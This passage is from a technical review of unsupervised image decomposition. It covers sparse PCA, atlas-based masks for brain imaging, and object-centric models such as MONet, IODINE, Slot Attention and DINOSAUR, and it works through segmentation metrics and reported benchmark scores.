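The researchers first tested the method on 250 noisy images of 20 by 20 pixels, which they made from three compact patterns. PCA and a sparse PCA without the grouping both returned scattered pixels, while the structured version recovered the original shapes. When the learned patterns were used to remove noise from 1,000 new images, the average error was 0.41 for PCA, 0.40 for sparse PCA and 0.34 for the structured version. The uncertainty in each average was about 0.007, so most of the improvement came from favoring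 compact patterns rather than from sparsity alone.

Jenatton and colleagues then used the AR set of faces, which has 26 cropped photographs of each of 100 people. In 12 of the 26, sunglasses or a scarf cover part of the face. When both methods learned 36 patterns, NMF's were sparse but their pixels did not have to be connected, while the structured method gave compact areas that they considered more natural segments, including eyes and mouths. *Sparse PCA* (2022) used a different algorithm for structured sparsity on the same set, and describes the shapes as matching intuitive parts such as the eyes, mouth and jaw "most of the time".

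Jenatton and colleagues acknowledge that judging such pictures is difficult and subjective, so they added a recognition test, using patterns learned from uncovered faces to identify people in sunglasses and scarves. Over ten runs, the structured method did significantly better than NMF with more than 100 patterns and about as well with fewer. PCA and unstructured sparse PCA did worse. Local patterns have an advantage in this test because a scarf disturbs only the patterns it covers. But the structured method beat NMF only with far more patterns than the 36 in the pictures, and a compact patch of cheek would help with recognition as much as an accurately outlined mouth. Accuracy varied little between random starts, but the patterns themselves may still have differed.

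Protein data provide stronger evidence that compactness can lead to real parts. In a 2009 version of the paper, Jenatton and colleagues applied the method to 12,000 successive arrangements of a two-protein complex. The three components matched stable substructures that biochemists already knew, including the place where the proteins bind. The result stayed much the same after they added calcium to the complex.

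Newer networks can depend on a similar penalty to keep their parts compact. *Discrete Facial Encoding* (2025) describes facial expressions as combinations of learned templates, each moving some points on a three-dimensional face. Without a sparsity penalty, the templates spread over broad areas of the face and became more alike.

These penalties give the data more influence than a fixed mask does. The user chooses how strongly to favour compact patterns, and the images influence where those patterns fall. If such a method learns an eye from aligned faces, the eye's position is evidence about the images, whereas under a fixed mask it may only reflect where the user centred the mask.

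### Where fixed masks work well

A fixed mask needs no training and adds only one multiplication per pixel. It also ties each branch to the same region in every run. Without masks, branches are interchangeable, so a branch that draws the mouth in one run might draw the forehead in the next. Joneidi suggests giving branches different fields of view to prevent such swaps. If experts have already mapped the parts and the images line up with the map, a mask can also encode that knowledge.

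Brain imaging often meets these conditions. Saxena, Kinsella and colleagues (2020), in *Localized semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (LocaNMF) of widefield calcium imaging data*, decomposed videos of activity across the surface of mouse brains. They used four anatomical landmarks to align each video with a standard atlas, and assigned every component to one atlas region. The components' spatial patterns could not be negative, and values outside the assigned region were penalized more the farther they lay from it. The researchers increased the penalty until at least 80 per cent of each component's summed squared values lay inside its region. Components could still extend somewhat past the borders, which allows for differences between animals.

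Across 20 sessions with ten mice, they counted how many components each rule needed to explain 99 per cent of the variance.

| Rule for location | Average number of components |
|---|---|
| None | 188 |
| At least 80 per cent inside the region | 205 |
| Entirely inside the region | 452 |

The flexible masks needed few extra components, while strict borders more than doubled the number. The learned components explained more of the variance than averaging the pixels in each region, which explained 65 per cent in a typical session, though part of the difference arises because averaging gives only one signal per region. The learned components also predicted the position of the mouse's paws better, explaining 29 per cent of the variance on unseen trials compared with 22 per cent for the averages.

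The components were similar across recordings of the same mouse on different days, whereas those from PCA and plain NMF often were not. Some of this stability comes from using the same atlas each time. But NMF that started from the atlas and ran without the location penalty gave less consistent components, so the penalty also contributed. Saxena and colleagues also point out that one could compare atlases by how well their decompositions generalise to new trials. Including a deliberately shifted atlas in that comparison would provide the control that Joneidi's masks lack.

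A mask from an atlas labels each component only by its region. *Distributed context-dependent choice information in mouse posterior cortex* applied the same method with ten regions and obtained about 200 components per animal, or roughly 20 per region. All the components in primary visual cortex share that label, so a researcher still has to find out what each one responds to.

Recent work still uses atlases this way. *Multimodal dataset linking wide‐field calcium imaging to behavior changes* (2025) corrects the recordings for movement and aligns them with an atlas before drawing the borders of brain areas over them. Other work derives the regions from the data. *Taming dimensionality in big neuroimaging data* (2026) develops a faster form of NMF for this purpose, as a complement to atlases. Gorriz and colleagues train an autoencoder on whole aligned brains and use the atlas only afterwards,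 to interpret what it has learned.

*RegionFM* (Zhang and Tang, 2026) shows that dividing an image can have drawbacks. The system diagnoses cognitive impairment from brain scans by adding up a score from each region, so the sum is a prediction, not an image. Software outlines the regions separately for each patient, which avoids the problem of imperfect alignment. To score a region, the system fills the rest of the brain with a uniform grey and passes the result to a network that was trained earlier on brain scans and then kept fixed.

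On 1,104 scans, half of them from people with Alzheimer's dementia, each model was scored by how often it ranked a random patient above a random healthy person, for which guessing scores 0.5. The better network scored 0.66 with 95 separate regions, 0.85 with 15 larger groups and 0.93 with the whole brain. On a smaller set of 226 people, there were only 14 groups because the anatomical labels did not include the insula. The groups did slightly better than the whole brain (0.73 compared with 0.68), but the results varied too much between random splits of the data for this difference to mean much. Fine divisions may do badly because the network was trained on whole brains, and few of its training images resembled a single region surrounded by grey.

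The grey filling also leaves the outline of the brain visible, so each region's score can depend on the brain's overall size and shape as well as on the region itself. Replacing the anatomical regions with random ones of the same size would show how much of each score comes from the anatomy.

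## What do learned masks add?

Unlike Joneidi's fixed masks, learned masks can follow an object that moves from one image to the next. Researchers developed them mainly on computer-generated scenes of a few simple objects. The program that renders such a scene also records which pixels belong to each object, so researchers can measure how well the components match the objects.

### The masked sum

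For each component, the network draws an appearance x_k, which is an ordinary image, and a mask m_k. The reconstruction is

x̂ = Σ_k m_k ⊙ x_k,

where the masks add up to one at every pixel. The components are the masked appearances m_k ⊙ x_k, so this is still an additive decomposition.

A network usually makes the masks add up to one at each pixel by giving each component a score there and applying the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. With scores of 2 and 0, two components get weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. A component can therefore gain weight at a pixel only if others lose it, whereas in a plain sum every component can contribute at full strength to the same pixel.

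This makes occlusion much easier to represent. Suppose the strip (3,3,1,1) shows a door in front of a wall that continues behind it. In a plain sum with a complete wall, the door's component has to cancel the hidden part:

(3,3,3,3) + (0,0,−2,−2) = (3,3,1,1).

If someone repaints the wall to (4,4,4,4), the door's component has to change to (0,0,−3,−3), although the door hasn't changed. In a masked sum, the original wall has the appearance (3,3,3,3) and the mask (1,1,0,0), while the door has the appearance (1,1,1,1) and the mask (0,0,1,1). Repainting the wall changes only the wall's appearance, because the door's component doesn't have to cancel the wall's values.

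An appearance does not affect the reconstruction where its mask is zero. The wall's appearance could be (3,3,0,7) and the sum would be the same. A sensible picture of the hidden wall therefore has to come from the limits of the decoder and from what it learned on other images. The formula also allows a learned mask to cover scattered pixels instead of a single region.

A masked sum represents transparent layers badly. When the strip was a scene behind a reflected haze, the true layers were (2,2,0,0) and (1,1,1,1), which add to 3 on the left. The masked sum takes a weighted average of the appearances, and no weighted average of 2 and 1 is 3. A network could double both appearances and give each a weight of one half, but then each would be twice as bright as the real layer.

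Several of these networks also have a training loss that discourages blending. It treats each pixel as coming from one of the appearances, with the mask weights as probabilities. Apart from a constant, the loss at a pixel with value x is

−log Σ_k m_k exp(−(x − x_k)²/2σ²),

where σ is a fixed tolerance. Suppose a shadow reduces the brightness of a floor from 3 to 1.5. A floor of 3 and a black shadow of 0, with a weight of one half each, give exactly 1.5 in the masked sum. But both appearances are 1.5 away from the pixel, so with σ = 0.5 the loss is 4.5. If a single component takes the whole pixel and draws 1.5 there, the loss is zero. Training therefore favours putting the shadow in the same component as the floor or the object.

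On the other hand, this loss prevents the masks from encoding a greyscale photograph by themselves. If only the squared error of x̂ mattered, a flat white appearance and a flat black one could reconstruct any such photograph exactly, because the mask weights can mix them into every shade of grey. This doesn't work under the mixture loss because most greys are too far from both black and white.

### Taking a share of what remains

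Burgess, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *MONet*, trained an attention network, which produces the masks one at a time, together with a variational autoencoder, which draws the appearances. MONet keeps track of the share of each pixel that no component has taken yet, called the scope. The scope s_0 starts at 1 everywhere. At step k, the attention network receives the image and the scope and returns a fraction α_k for each pixel, and then

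m_k = s_{k−1} ⊙ α_k

s_k = s_{k−1} ⊙ (1 − α_k).

The last mask is whatever share of each pixel remains, so the masks add up to one. On the strip, a first fraction of (0.9,0.9,0.1,0.1) gives the wall most of the left side and leaves a scope of (0.1,0.1,0.9,0.9). If the next fraction is (0.5,0.5,1,1), the door's mask is (0.05,0.05,0.9,0.9), and the remaining (0.05,0.05,0,0) goes to the last component. Joneidi's branches also receive what the others leave over, but that leftover is brightness rather than a share of each pixel.

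The autoencoder receives the whole image and the mask, and the loss weights its errors by the mask. The same autoencoder produces every component, each from a code of 16 numbers. It must also reproduce each component's mask from the same code, which discourages very intricate masks.

Its decoder is a spatial broadcast decoder, which Watters, Matthey and colleagues (2019) designed for single autoencoders in *Spatial Broadcast Decoder*. A standard convolutional decoder turns the code into a small grid and enlarges it in stages. Its filters have no direct information about their position in the image, so it has difficulty learning to draw an object in a particular place. The broadcast decoder copies the entire code to every pixel, appends the pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates, and applies a few convolutional layers at full size. To draw a disc, it only has to compare each pixel's coordinates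 with the centre and radius in the code. Watters and colleagues acknowledge that a standard decoder may sometimes be better at placing patterns relative to one another or capturing long-range patterns. This weakness of the broadcast decoder can be useful in a decomposition, because it makes it hard to draw several objects in unrelated places at once.

Burgess and colleagues tested whether a limited autoencoder works better when the masks are right. They rendered pictures of a room with one to three visible objects and replaced the learned masks with their own. One network received the true masks of the objects, walls, floor and sky. Another reconstructed the entire picture as one component. A third received true masks from a different picture, which had realistic shapes and sizes but did not match the scene. Reconstruction error was lowest with the true masks and highest with the wrong ones,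 so dividing a picture helped only when the masks matched its contents.

When MONet learned its own masks on these rooms, it gave separate components to the floor and to each object, but it combined the walls with the sky and included some shadows with the objects. The appearances continued plausibly behind the objects in front. In another set of images, of flat coloured shapes, most appearances were a single colour that filled the whole picture. Only the mask contained the shape, so people can read such a component only with its mask applied.

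*GENESIS* (Engelcke, Kosiorek and colleagues, 2019) kept the rule for dividing up the remaining share but gave each component two codes, one for its mask and one for its appearance. It also learns how the components depend on one another, so it can generate new scenes. For rooms, it drew the floor and sky together, then the objects, then sections of wall.

### Slots that compete

MONet and GENESIS produce their masks in sequence. IODINE, the network Greff, Lopez Kaufman and colleagues (2019) present in *Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference*, instead treats all components alike. It has several latent vectors, called slots, and a shared broadcast decoder turns each slot into an appearance and a mask score. A softmax over the scores gives the masks.

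IODINE starts with a guess for every slot and typically improves these guesses over five rounds. In each round, a refinement network receives the image, the current appearances and masks, and the direction in which changing the slot would reduce the loss. It also receives a map of how well the other slots alone explain each pixel, much like Joneidi's all-but-one residual. Removing only this map made no noticeable difference, although the remaining inputs may have carried similar information.

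*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) moved the competition earlier, before the model draws anything.

1. A convolutional encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, each with information about its position.
2. The slots start as random vectors, all from the same learned distribution.
3. The network scores how well each slot matches each feature vector. A softmax over the slots divides every location among them.
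4. Each slot takes a weighted average of the features it has won, and a small recurrent network uses this average to update it.
5. After three rounds of steps 3 and 4, a broadcast decoder draws an appearance and a mask for each slot.

If step 3 applied the softmax over the locations, as standard attention does, several slots could concentrate on the same object. Because the slots start at random, a slot that holds a cube in one picture may hold a sphere in the next. People therefore cannot learn what "component 3" stands for, though they could if it had a fixed mask over the mouth.

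Slot Attention trained in about a day on eight graphics processors, while IODINE took a week on the same hardware. Later work has mostly built on Slot Attention. In *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) still describe it as a leading approach, but consider existing versions too sensitive to low-level features and too weak on shapes and contours.

Its successors mostly change what the slots reconstruct or how they reconstruct it. According to *QASA* (2026), DINOSAUR reconstructs features instead of pixels, using a network trained earlier on other images, SLATE replaces the simple decoder with one that builds the image piece by piece, and LSD and SlotDiffusion use diffusion models. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes extensions to video, including SAVi, which predicts motion, SAVi++, which predicts depth, and STEVE, which works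 on real footage.

### How to score a set of masks

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares two ways of grouping pixels by counting pairs. Let T be the number of pairs that belong together in the true grouping, P the number that belong together in the predicted one, and S the number that belong together in both. If there are M pairs in total, chance alone would give an overlap of about E = TP/M, and

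ARI = (S − E) / ((T + P)/2 − E).

ARI is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance, however the groups are named or numbered. For soft masks, each pixel is usually assigned to the component with the largest weight. FG-ARI is ARI computed only on pixels in foreground objects.

Mean best overlap (mBO) is the average, over all true objects, of each object's highest intersection over union with any predicted mask. Intersection over union is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Engelcke and colleagues used this calculation and called it "mean segmentation covering".

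For example, a strip of six pixels might have a background pixel at each end and two objects of two pixels each in between. The digits below show the component assigned to each pixel.

| Predicted grouping | FG-ARI | ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 2 2 3 3 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 2 2 2 (cut in the middle) | 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 1 2 3 4 4 1 (one object split) | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 1 1 1 1 1 1 (one component) | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

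For the strip cut in the middle, the true grouping has three pairs, the predicted one has six, and two pairs are in both. There are 15 pairs in total, so E is 3 × 6/15 = 1.2 and the ARI is (2 − 1.2)/(4.5 − 1.2), or about 0.24. The only errors are in the background, which FG-ARI leaves out, so the cut gets a perfect FG-ARI score even though it ignores the objects' outlines.

Engelcke and colleagues introduced their score because they thought FG-ARI did not detect when objects were split. The third row shows that splitting can lower FG-ARI a good deal, so the clearer problem is that FG-ARI ignores the background. *Unsupervised Layered Image Decomposition into Object Prototypes* (Monnier, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) points to an example from the official IODINE code in which FG-ARI is 100 per cent but full ARI, which includes the background, is only 20 per cent.

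### Scores on synthetic scenes

The standard comparison uses three sets of images. Each CLEVR6 image shows three to six rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders. Multi-dSprites images contain flat coloured shapes that may overlap, and each Tetrominoes image contains three non-overlapping pieces, each made of four squares. The figures are FG-ARI in per cent, averaged over five random starts.

| Model | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
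|---|---|---|---|
| MONet | 96.2 | 90.4 | – |
| IODINE | 98.8 | 76.7 | 99.2 |
| Slot Attention | 98.8 | 91.3 | 99.5 |
| Slot MLP | 60.4 | 60.3 | 25.1 |

GENESIS was tested on different images, which show rendered block towers. It scored 0.73 in FG-ARI and 0.60 in mean best overlap, compared with 0.63 and 0.49 for MONet.

Slot MLP is a control in which an ordinary network computes all the slots at once, without making them compete for features. It still combines appearances using masks that add up to one, but it does far worse. So the masked sum alone is not enough to separate objects reliably, even in these simple scenes.

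The high scores need some qualification. Slot Attention typically spread the plain background over all its slots, which didn't lower its scores because FG-ARI excludes background pixels. On Tetrominoes, one of its five runs cut the pictures into stripes, and Locatello and colleagues left that run out of the average. They could have spotted it without labels, because its reconstruction error was much higher than that of the other runs. Greff and colleagues trained IODINE without labels, but they chose the settings with the best average FG-ARI, which requires the true masks.

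### A strong decoder can make the masks useless

If every appearance is the complete image x, then

Σ_k m_k ⊙ x = x

for any masks that add up to one. The masks could follow the objects, form stripes, or give everything to one component, and the error would be zero each time. So the masked sum has the same kind of freedom as the plain sum, provided that the decoder can draw the whole image.

A weak decoder removes that freedom. Suppose a decoder can only draw a flat grey and every mask weight is 0 or 1. For the strip (3,3,1,1), masks that follow the wall and the door leave no error. The wrong cut, with masks (1,0,0,0) and (0,1,1,1), leaves a squared error of about 2.7, and a single component leaves 4. The correct masks now have the lowest error because both alternatives put wall and door pixels in the same region, where a flat grey can't match them all.

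Engelcke, Parker Jones and Posner (2020), in *Reconstruction Bottlenecks in Object-Centric Generative Models*, tested this idea on GENESIS. They varied the capacity of the model that draws each component's appearance and left the mask network unchanged. One version kept the broadcast decoder for appearances, with codes of 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 numbers. The other used a stronger convolutional encoder and decoder, the same kind that GENESIS uses for masks, with codes of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. They trained each combination on three sets of images (Multi-dSprites, block towers and rooms) from three random starts, for a total of 90 networks, and measured ARI and mean best overlap on 300 unseen images from each set.

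With the broadcast decoder, GENESIS divided the scenes at every code length. The scores dropped slightly for the shortest codes, probably because the appearances lacked detail. With the strong decoder, it found object-like components only within a narrow range of short codes. When the code was too long, the networks consistently put the entire image into one component. The reconstructions could still be good, so the reconstruction error alone would not have revealed the failure.

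To see why, Engelcke and colleagues also trained each appearance network by itself on whole images, without masks. They set a target reconstruction error of 0.5655 and stopped training after 500,000 steps. These are the results for Multi-dSprites.

| Code length | Broadcast decoder alone | Strong decoder alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5885 | 0.6008 |
| 8 | 0.5730 | 0.5697 |
| 16 | 0.5697 | 0.5660 |
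| 32 | 0.5676 | Target after 79,000 steps |
| 256 | 0.5674 | Target after 8,000 steps |

The broadcast decoder did not reach the target on any of the three sets, and codes longer than 32 numbers hardly helped. Its structure limited it, so even with long codes it needed several components to draw a scene well, but the strong decoder could draw a whole scene once the code was long enough. GENESIS divided scenes at roughly the code lengths where the appearance network did poorly by itself, up to about 8 numbers.

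These results show that limiting the capacity of the code or the decoder encourages the network to use more than one component. Masks determine how the components share the image once there are several, but they don't themselves encourage the network to divide it. They also make it possible to represent occlusion and to represent an object's outline separately from its colour. In the two-ball experiments, additive decoders with very short codes often separated the balls, which suggests that limited capacity can sometimes produce a division without masks. The GENESIS experiment included no version without masks, so it can't show how much worse the division would have been without them.

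The two versions also had different encoders, so the decoder may not account for all of the difference between them. The effect of code length within the strong version does not have this problem. The result also may not hold for networks that treat their components alike. *GENESIS-V2* (Engelcke, Parker Jones and Posner, 2021), by the same researchers, suggests that a fixed order could contribute to the collapse because some components receive larger corrections during training than others. Its new network avoids a fixed order by choosing pixels at random and grouping other pixels with similar features around them.

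IODINE, which has no fixed order, provides some related evidence. When Greff and colleagues replaced its broadcast decoder with a standard one, its FG-ARI on CLEVR6 fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Slots often held several objects, and some objects appeared in several slots. But the model did not collapse to a single component, and the researchers had done little to tune the new decoder.

Limiting the decoder's capacity works best when the objects in a scene are about equally hard to draw, as Engelcke and colleagues note. In a real room, a decoder weak enough to need separate components for two plain walls might need several for one patterned chair.

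### Sprites that people can inspect

In all these networks, seeing what a component can look like requires running the decoder on different codes. Monnier and colleagues make the components directly visible by building every scene from a small set of learned pictures called sprites. Each sprite has colours and a transparency channel, which acts as its mask. For every image, networks predict how to move, resize and recolour the sprites and which ones lie in front.

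The method pastes the resulting layers one over another. If layer l has colours o_l and mask a_l, the picture after adding it is

c_l = a_l ⊙ o_l + (1 − a_l) ⊙ c_{l−1}.

This is the standard formula for pasting a foreground onto a background, applied repeatedly. If the background covers the whole picture, the formula is also a masked sum, because the visible shares of the layers add up to one at every pixel. The method chooses sprites one layer at a time, picking the one that gives the lowest error while the others stay fixed, much as Joneidi updates his branches in turn. A small penalty for each sprite discourages using more than necessary.

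A mask and its colours can partly substitute for each other. For example, half-transparent white can look like grey. Monnier and colleagues add noise to the masks during training, which pushes the mask weights towards 0 or 1. They report that this noise was crucial for getting clear masks.

The sprites matched the objects about as well as the slots did, with FG-ARI scores of 97.2 on CLEVR6, 92.5 on Multi-dSprites and 99.6 on Tetrominoes. The researchers left out one failed run on Multi-dSprites. Before computing FG-ARI, they took the pixels that the model had assigned to the background and reassigned them to the nearest object. The full ARI scores were 90.7, 95.1 and 99.8, in the same order.

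A sprite keeps its identity from one image to the next, so a person only has to interpret it once. On CLEVR6, the method learned separate sprites for the rubber and metal versions of each shape. The researchers could then swap the sprites in a scene, or change an object's colour, position or size, without first working out what each number in a code did. Inspecting the sprites also revealed that one sprite on Multi-dSprites had become a triangle instead of a heart, a mistake that a good overall score would hide. This apparently happened because the triangle could match a heart at three different angles.

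This clarity depends on knowing a lot about the images beforehand. The researchers supplied one sprite for each kind of object and as many layers as the largest number of objects in a scene. A sprite can also change only in ways the method allows, which suits a cube better than a face that smiles or turns.

### Objects or parts of objects?

In most of these scenes, the components matched whole objects. This is easier here than elsewhere because the objects are mostly uniform in colour and have no separately moving parts. Colour helped but was not essential. Slot Attention scored 98.5 on a greyscale version of CLEVR6, but only 69.4 on white shapes against black, where overlapping shapes merge into one.

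What a network treats as a unit also depends on its settings. When Greff and colleagues trained IODINE with only three or five slots on scenes of up to six objects, it learned to put several objects in one slot, and giving it more slots after training did not separate them. They also ran a trained IODINE repeatedly on one image of Tetris blocks that could be divided in three ways. It returned different divisions, not all of them valid. The components of a single image are therefore not always identifiable, even with the same network.

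Greff and colleagues also varied the numbers in a slot one at a time. In the examples they show, each change affects a single property of one object, such as its colour or position, whereas changing one number in an ordinary variational autoencoder affected several objects at once. This is some evidence that the slots are readable, although the researchers themselves named the changes.

None of these methods has a rule that distinguishes an object from a part. A decoder that can draw a complete face has little need for a separate mouth component. A weaker decoder might need several components, but these could just as well be skin, hair and shadow as eyes and a mouth. Greff and colleagues list CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, among the collections that show one object against a background. By that standard, putting the whole face into one component is a success, even though someone looking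 for facial parts would consider it a failure.

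## Do learned masks find parts in photographs?

Slot models separate the plain cubes and spheres of rendered scenes almost perfectly. Photographs are harder because an object such as a jacket can contain a dozen colours and still match the wall behind it. Photographs also have no record of which pixel belongs to which object, so scores depend on outlines people have drawn.

### A grid that ignores the picture

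To interpret a score, we need to know what score a method could get without looking at the image. Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) introduced block masks for this purpose in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*. Block masks divide every image into the same grid of rectangles, one for each of the network's slots. With 11 slots, for example, the image has three columns of three or four blocks each.

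Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object and distant ones to different objects, so any division into compact regions will partly agree with the true outlines. Cutting the six-pixel strip in the middle, which gave a perfect FG-ARI, in effect produced two block masks.

Seitzer and colleagues used two sets of realistic rendered scenes, MOVi-C and MOVi-E. Both place scanned real objects, drawn from a collection of about 1,000, on detailed backgrounds. MOVi-C scenes contain 3 to 10 objects and MOVi-E scenes 11 to 23. The scores are percentages, obtained with 11 masks for MOVi-C and 24 for MOVi-E.

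| Method | MOVi-C FG-ARI | MOVi-C mBO | MOVi-E FG-ARI | MOVi-E mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block masks | 43.8 | 27.5 | 45.4 | 24.3 |
| Slot Attention | 43.8 | 26.2 | 45.0 | 24.0 |
| SLATE | 43.6 | 26.5 | 44.4 | 23.6 |
| K-means on pretrained features | 48.9 | 38.5 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| DINOSAUR | 68.6 | 39.1 | 65.1 | 35.5 |

Slot Attention, which reconstructs pixels, did no better than the grid, even with a stronger encoder than the original version used. Its FG-ARI of 43.8 might have looked like partial success without the grid for comparison. According to Seitzer and colleagues, Slot Attention often fails by producing block-like masks.

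It failed on real photographs too. On COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects, its masks formed patterns unrelated to what the pictures showed. *When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026) quotes an mBO of 17.2 for it on COCO. SLATE began to pick out some backgrounds, but its scores fell if training went on too long, and even with early stopping it did worse than K-means clustering.

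### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

DINOSAUR, the network that Seitzer and colleagues proposed, keeps Slot Attention but changes what the slots have to reconstruct. A vision transformer cuts the photograph into square patches, typically 14 rows of 14, and computes several hundred numbers, called features, for each patch. The transformer has already learned from another collection, ImageNet, by a method called DINO, which trains a network to give similar outputs for different crops of the same photograph. DINOSAUR leaves this network unchanged and minimises

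|h − Σ_k m_k ⊙ y_k|²,

where h contains the features of all the patches, y_k is the slot's prediction of them and m_k is its mask. This is the masked sum from before, except that the components add up to features and not to the photograph.

A small example shows why this can help. Suppose a striped curtain with pixels (3,1,3,1) hangs beside a plain wall with pixels (3,3). Each of two components can draw only one flat shade, and every pixel belongs to one component. Grouping the 3s in one component and the 1s in the other gives zero error. Separating the curtain from the wall gives an error of 4, because the curtain's average is 2 and each of its four pixels differs from that by 1. So the wrong division has the lower pixel error.

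Now suppose the pretrained network gives every curtain pixel the feature value 5 and every wall pixel the value 2. Separating curtain from wall then gives zero error, while grouping by brightness gives an error of 9. Real features are less uniform, but DINOSAUR relies on them varying less within an object than pixel values do.

The improvement could also have come from giving Slot Attention better features as input. Seitzer and colleagues checked this on COCO by changing the encoder and the reconstruction target separately.

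| Encoder | Target: pixels | Target: DINO features |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | Patterns unrelated to objects | FG-ARI 40.9, mBO 27.9 |
| Pretrained and frozen | Stripes | FG-ARI 40.5, mBO 27.7 |

Even the pretrained encoder produced stripes when the target was pixels. With features as the target, an encoder trained from scratch worked just as well as the pretrained one. The two encoders have different architectures, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

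### How much was already in the features?

If the features are so uniform within objects, grouping them may not require slots. One test is to cluster the patches of each image separately with k-means, using as many clusters as there are slots. On MOVi-C, the mBO of k-means was almost as high as DINOSAUR's, but its FG-ARI was 20 points lower. On MOVi-E, its mBO was no higher than the grid's with 24 clusters, but rose to 35.2 with 11 clusters, about the same as DINOSAUR's best.

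On COCO, *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024) lists an mBO of 28.8 for DINO features without slots and 31.6 for a version of DINOSAUR whose decoder is not a masked sum. With the masked sum, DINOSAUR scored 27.7. Small differences between figures from separate papers mean little, but much of the agreement with human outlines evidently comes from the pretrained features. The slots mainly improve how the patches are divided among objects, which FG-ARI measures.

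### The decoder affects what counts as a unit

The other decoder is a transformer that predicts the patches one at a time, row by row, from all the slots and the earlier patches. It has no masks of its own, so Seitzer and colleagues derived masks from how strongly it relied on each slot when predicting each patch. COCO's outlines allow two versions of mBO. One treats each object separately, and the other merges all objects of the same category, so a flock of sheep becomes a single region.

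| Decoder | Reconstruction error | FG-ARI | mBO, objects | mBO, categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked sum | 0.31 | 40.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| Transformer | 0.16 | 34.1 | 31.6 | 39.7 |

The transformer decoder halved the error and raised both versions of mBO, but it raised the category score more than twice as much as the object score. It tends to put several sheep in one slot, whereas the masked sum separates them better. In a test on MOVi-C with the masked sum, DINOSAUR separated copies of the same object about as well as different objects. For an additive decomposition, the relevant scores are therefore in the first row, where mBO is lower but FG-ARI is higher.

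The limit on capacity matters here as well, because a strong decoder could make the slots useless, as it did in the GENESIS experiments. When Seitzer and colleagues used a pretrained network with smaller patches, 784 per image instead of 196, the transformer decoder needed only one or two slots for the whole photograph. The object mBO fell to 16.6. Shrinking the target back to 196 patches raised it to 32.0.

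### Is this still unsupervised?

DINOSAUR is unsupervised in the sense that neither it nor the network that supplies its features was trained with labels or outlines. Replacing the DINO features with those from a network trained on labels to classify ImageNet photographs lowered the object mBO on COCO from 31.6 to 26.3.

But the groups depend on more than the COCO photographs. They also depend on features a network learned from ImageNet, another large collection, whose images people chose. ImageNet photographs often show one main object, so two crops of the same photograph are likely to show parts of that object. Training a network to treat the crops alike may therefore lead it to group those parts together. This cannot be the whole explanation, because features from MAE, a method that learns by filling in hidden patches, also worked reasonably well.

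Human outlines also influenced the settings. Seitzer and colleagues used six slots for one set of photographs and seven for COCO partly because those numbers scored well against the outlines. The training was still unsupervised, but that doesn't mean the network discovered objects without any human input. The same caution applies to results on aligned faces.

### A test on annotated parts

All these scores are for whole objects. Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, looked for parts directly, using two models, each with two levels of slots. Both models reconstruct pretrained features with a masked sum at each level.

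The top-down model divides the photograph among seven object slots, then applies Slot Attention again inside each object's mask to get four part slots per object, or 28 in total. The bottom-up model starts with 32 part slots and groups them into seven object slots. The baselines are ordinary DINOSAUR models trained with 7 and 35 slots.

The masks were scored on COCO and on PACO, which outlines both objects and their parts, such as a mug and its handle. The PACO test used 2,183 photographs that also belong to COCO's validation set. Predicted and annotated masks were paired one to one, and a part counted as located if its pair had an intersection over union of at least 0.5. All figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

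| Model | COCO FG-ARI | COCO mBO | PACO object mBO | PACO parts located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR, 7 slots | 39.92 | 28.01 | 18.20 | – |
| DINOSAUR, 35 slots | 20.31 | 22.94 | 23.06 | – |
| Top-down | 37.61 | 26.29 | 16.99 | 2.21 |
| Bottom-up | 41.30 | 27.86 | 18.13 | 1.74 |

On COCO, the two-level models found objects about as well as DINOSAUR with seven slots, but they located only about 2 per cent of the annotated parts. Changing the pretrained network, even to a much larger one, did not help, and the best result was 2.27 per cent.

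Part of the problem is resolution. The main models divide a 224-by-224-pixel input into 14-by-14-pixel patches. If a mask consists of whole patches, a 10-by-10-pixel part inside one patch can reach an overlap of at most 100/196, or 0.51. If the part is split evenly between two patches, the overlap is 0.26 for a mask of both patches and 0.20 for a mask of either one. Small parts could therefore fail the test even if the network had detected them.

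The networks also missed most of PACO's objects. At the same threshold, the top-down model located 4.69 per cent of them and the bottom-up model 5.82 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raised the share of parts located to only about 10 per cent. So the result is strong evidence that the networks do not outline parts well, but weaker evidence that they cannot tell parts apart at all.

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues did not score block masks on parts, so we don't know whether 2.21 per cent is better than a grid of 28 equal rectangles would score. They did not score the ordinary model's 35 slots on parts either.

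### Assigning parts to objects

Both models did much better on another measure in the same test. When a model had located a part and the part's object slot matched an annotated object, that object was the right one 96.19 per cent of the time for the top-down model and 97.68 per cent for the bottom-up model.

Only 0.73 and 0.60 per cent of the annotated parts met both conditions. Out of 10,000 parts, the top-down model located about 221, but only 73 of these entered the calculation. Of those 73, about 70 had the right object.

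The model's design also makes high accuracy likely, because the top-down model finds parts only inside an object's mask. If the mask matches a mug and a piece inside it matches a handle, the handle will almost always belong to that mug. When Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.25 to count looser matches, the share of parts included in the calculation rose to 5.61 per cent and accuracy fell to 91.55 per cent. The models link pieces to the right objects, but this does not make up for the parts they miss.

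### The number of slots affects the level of detail

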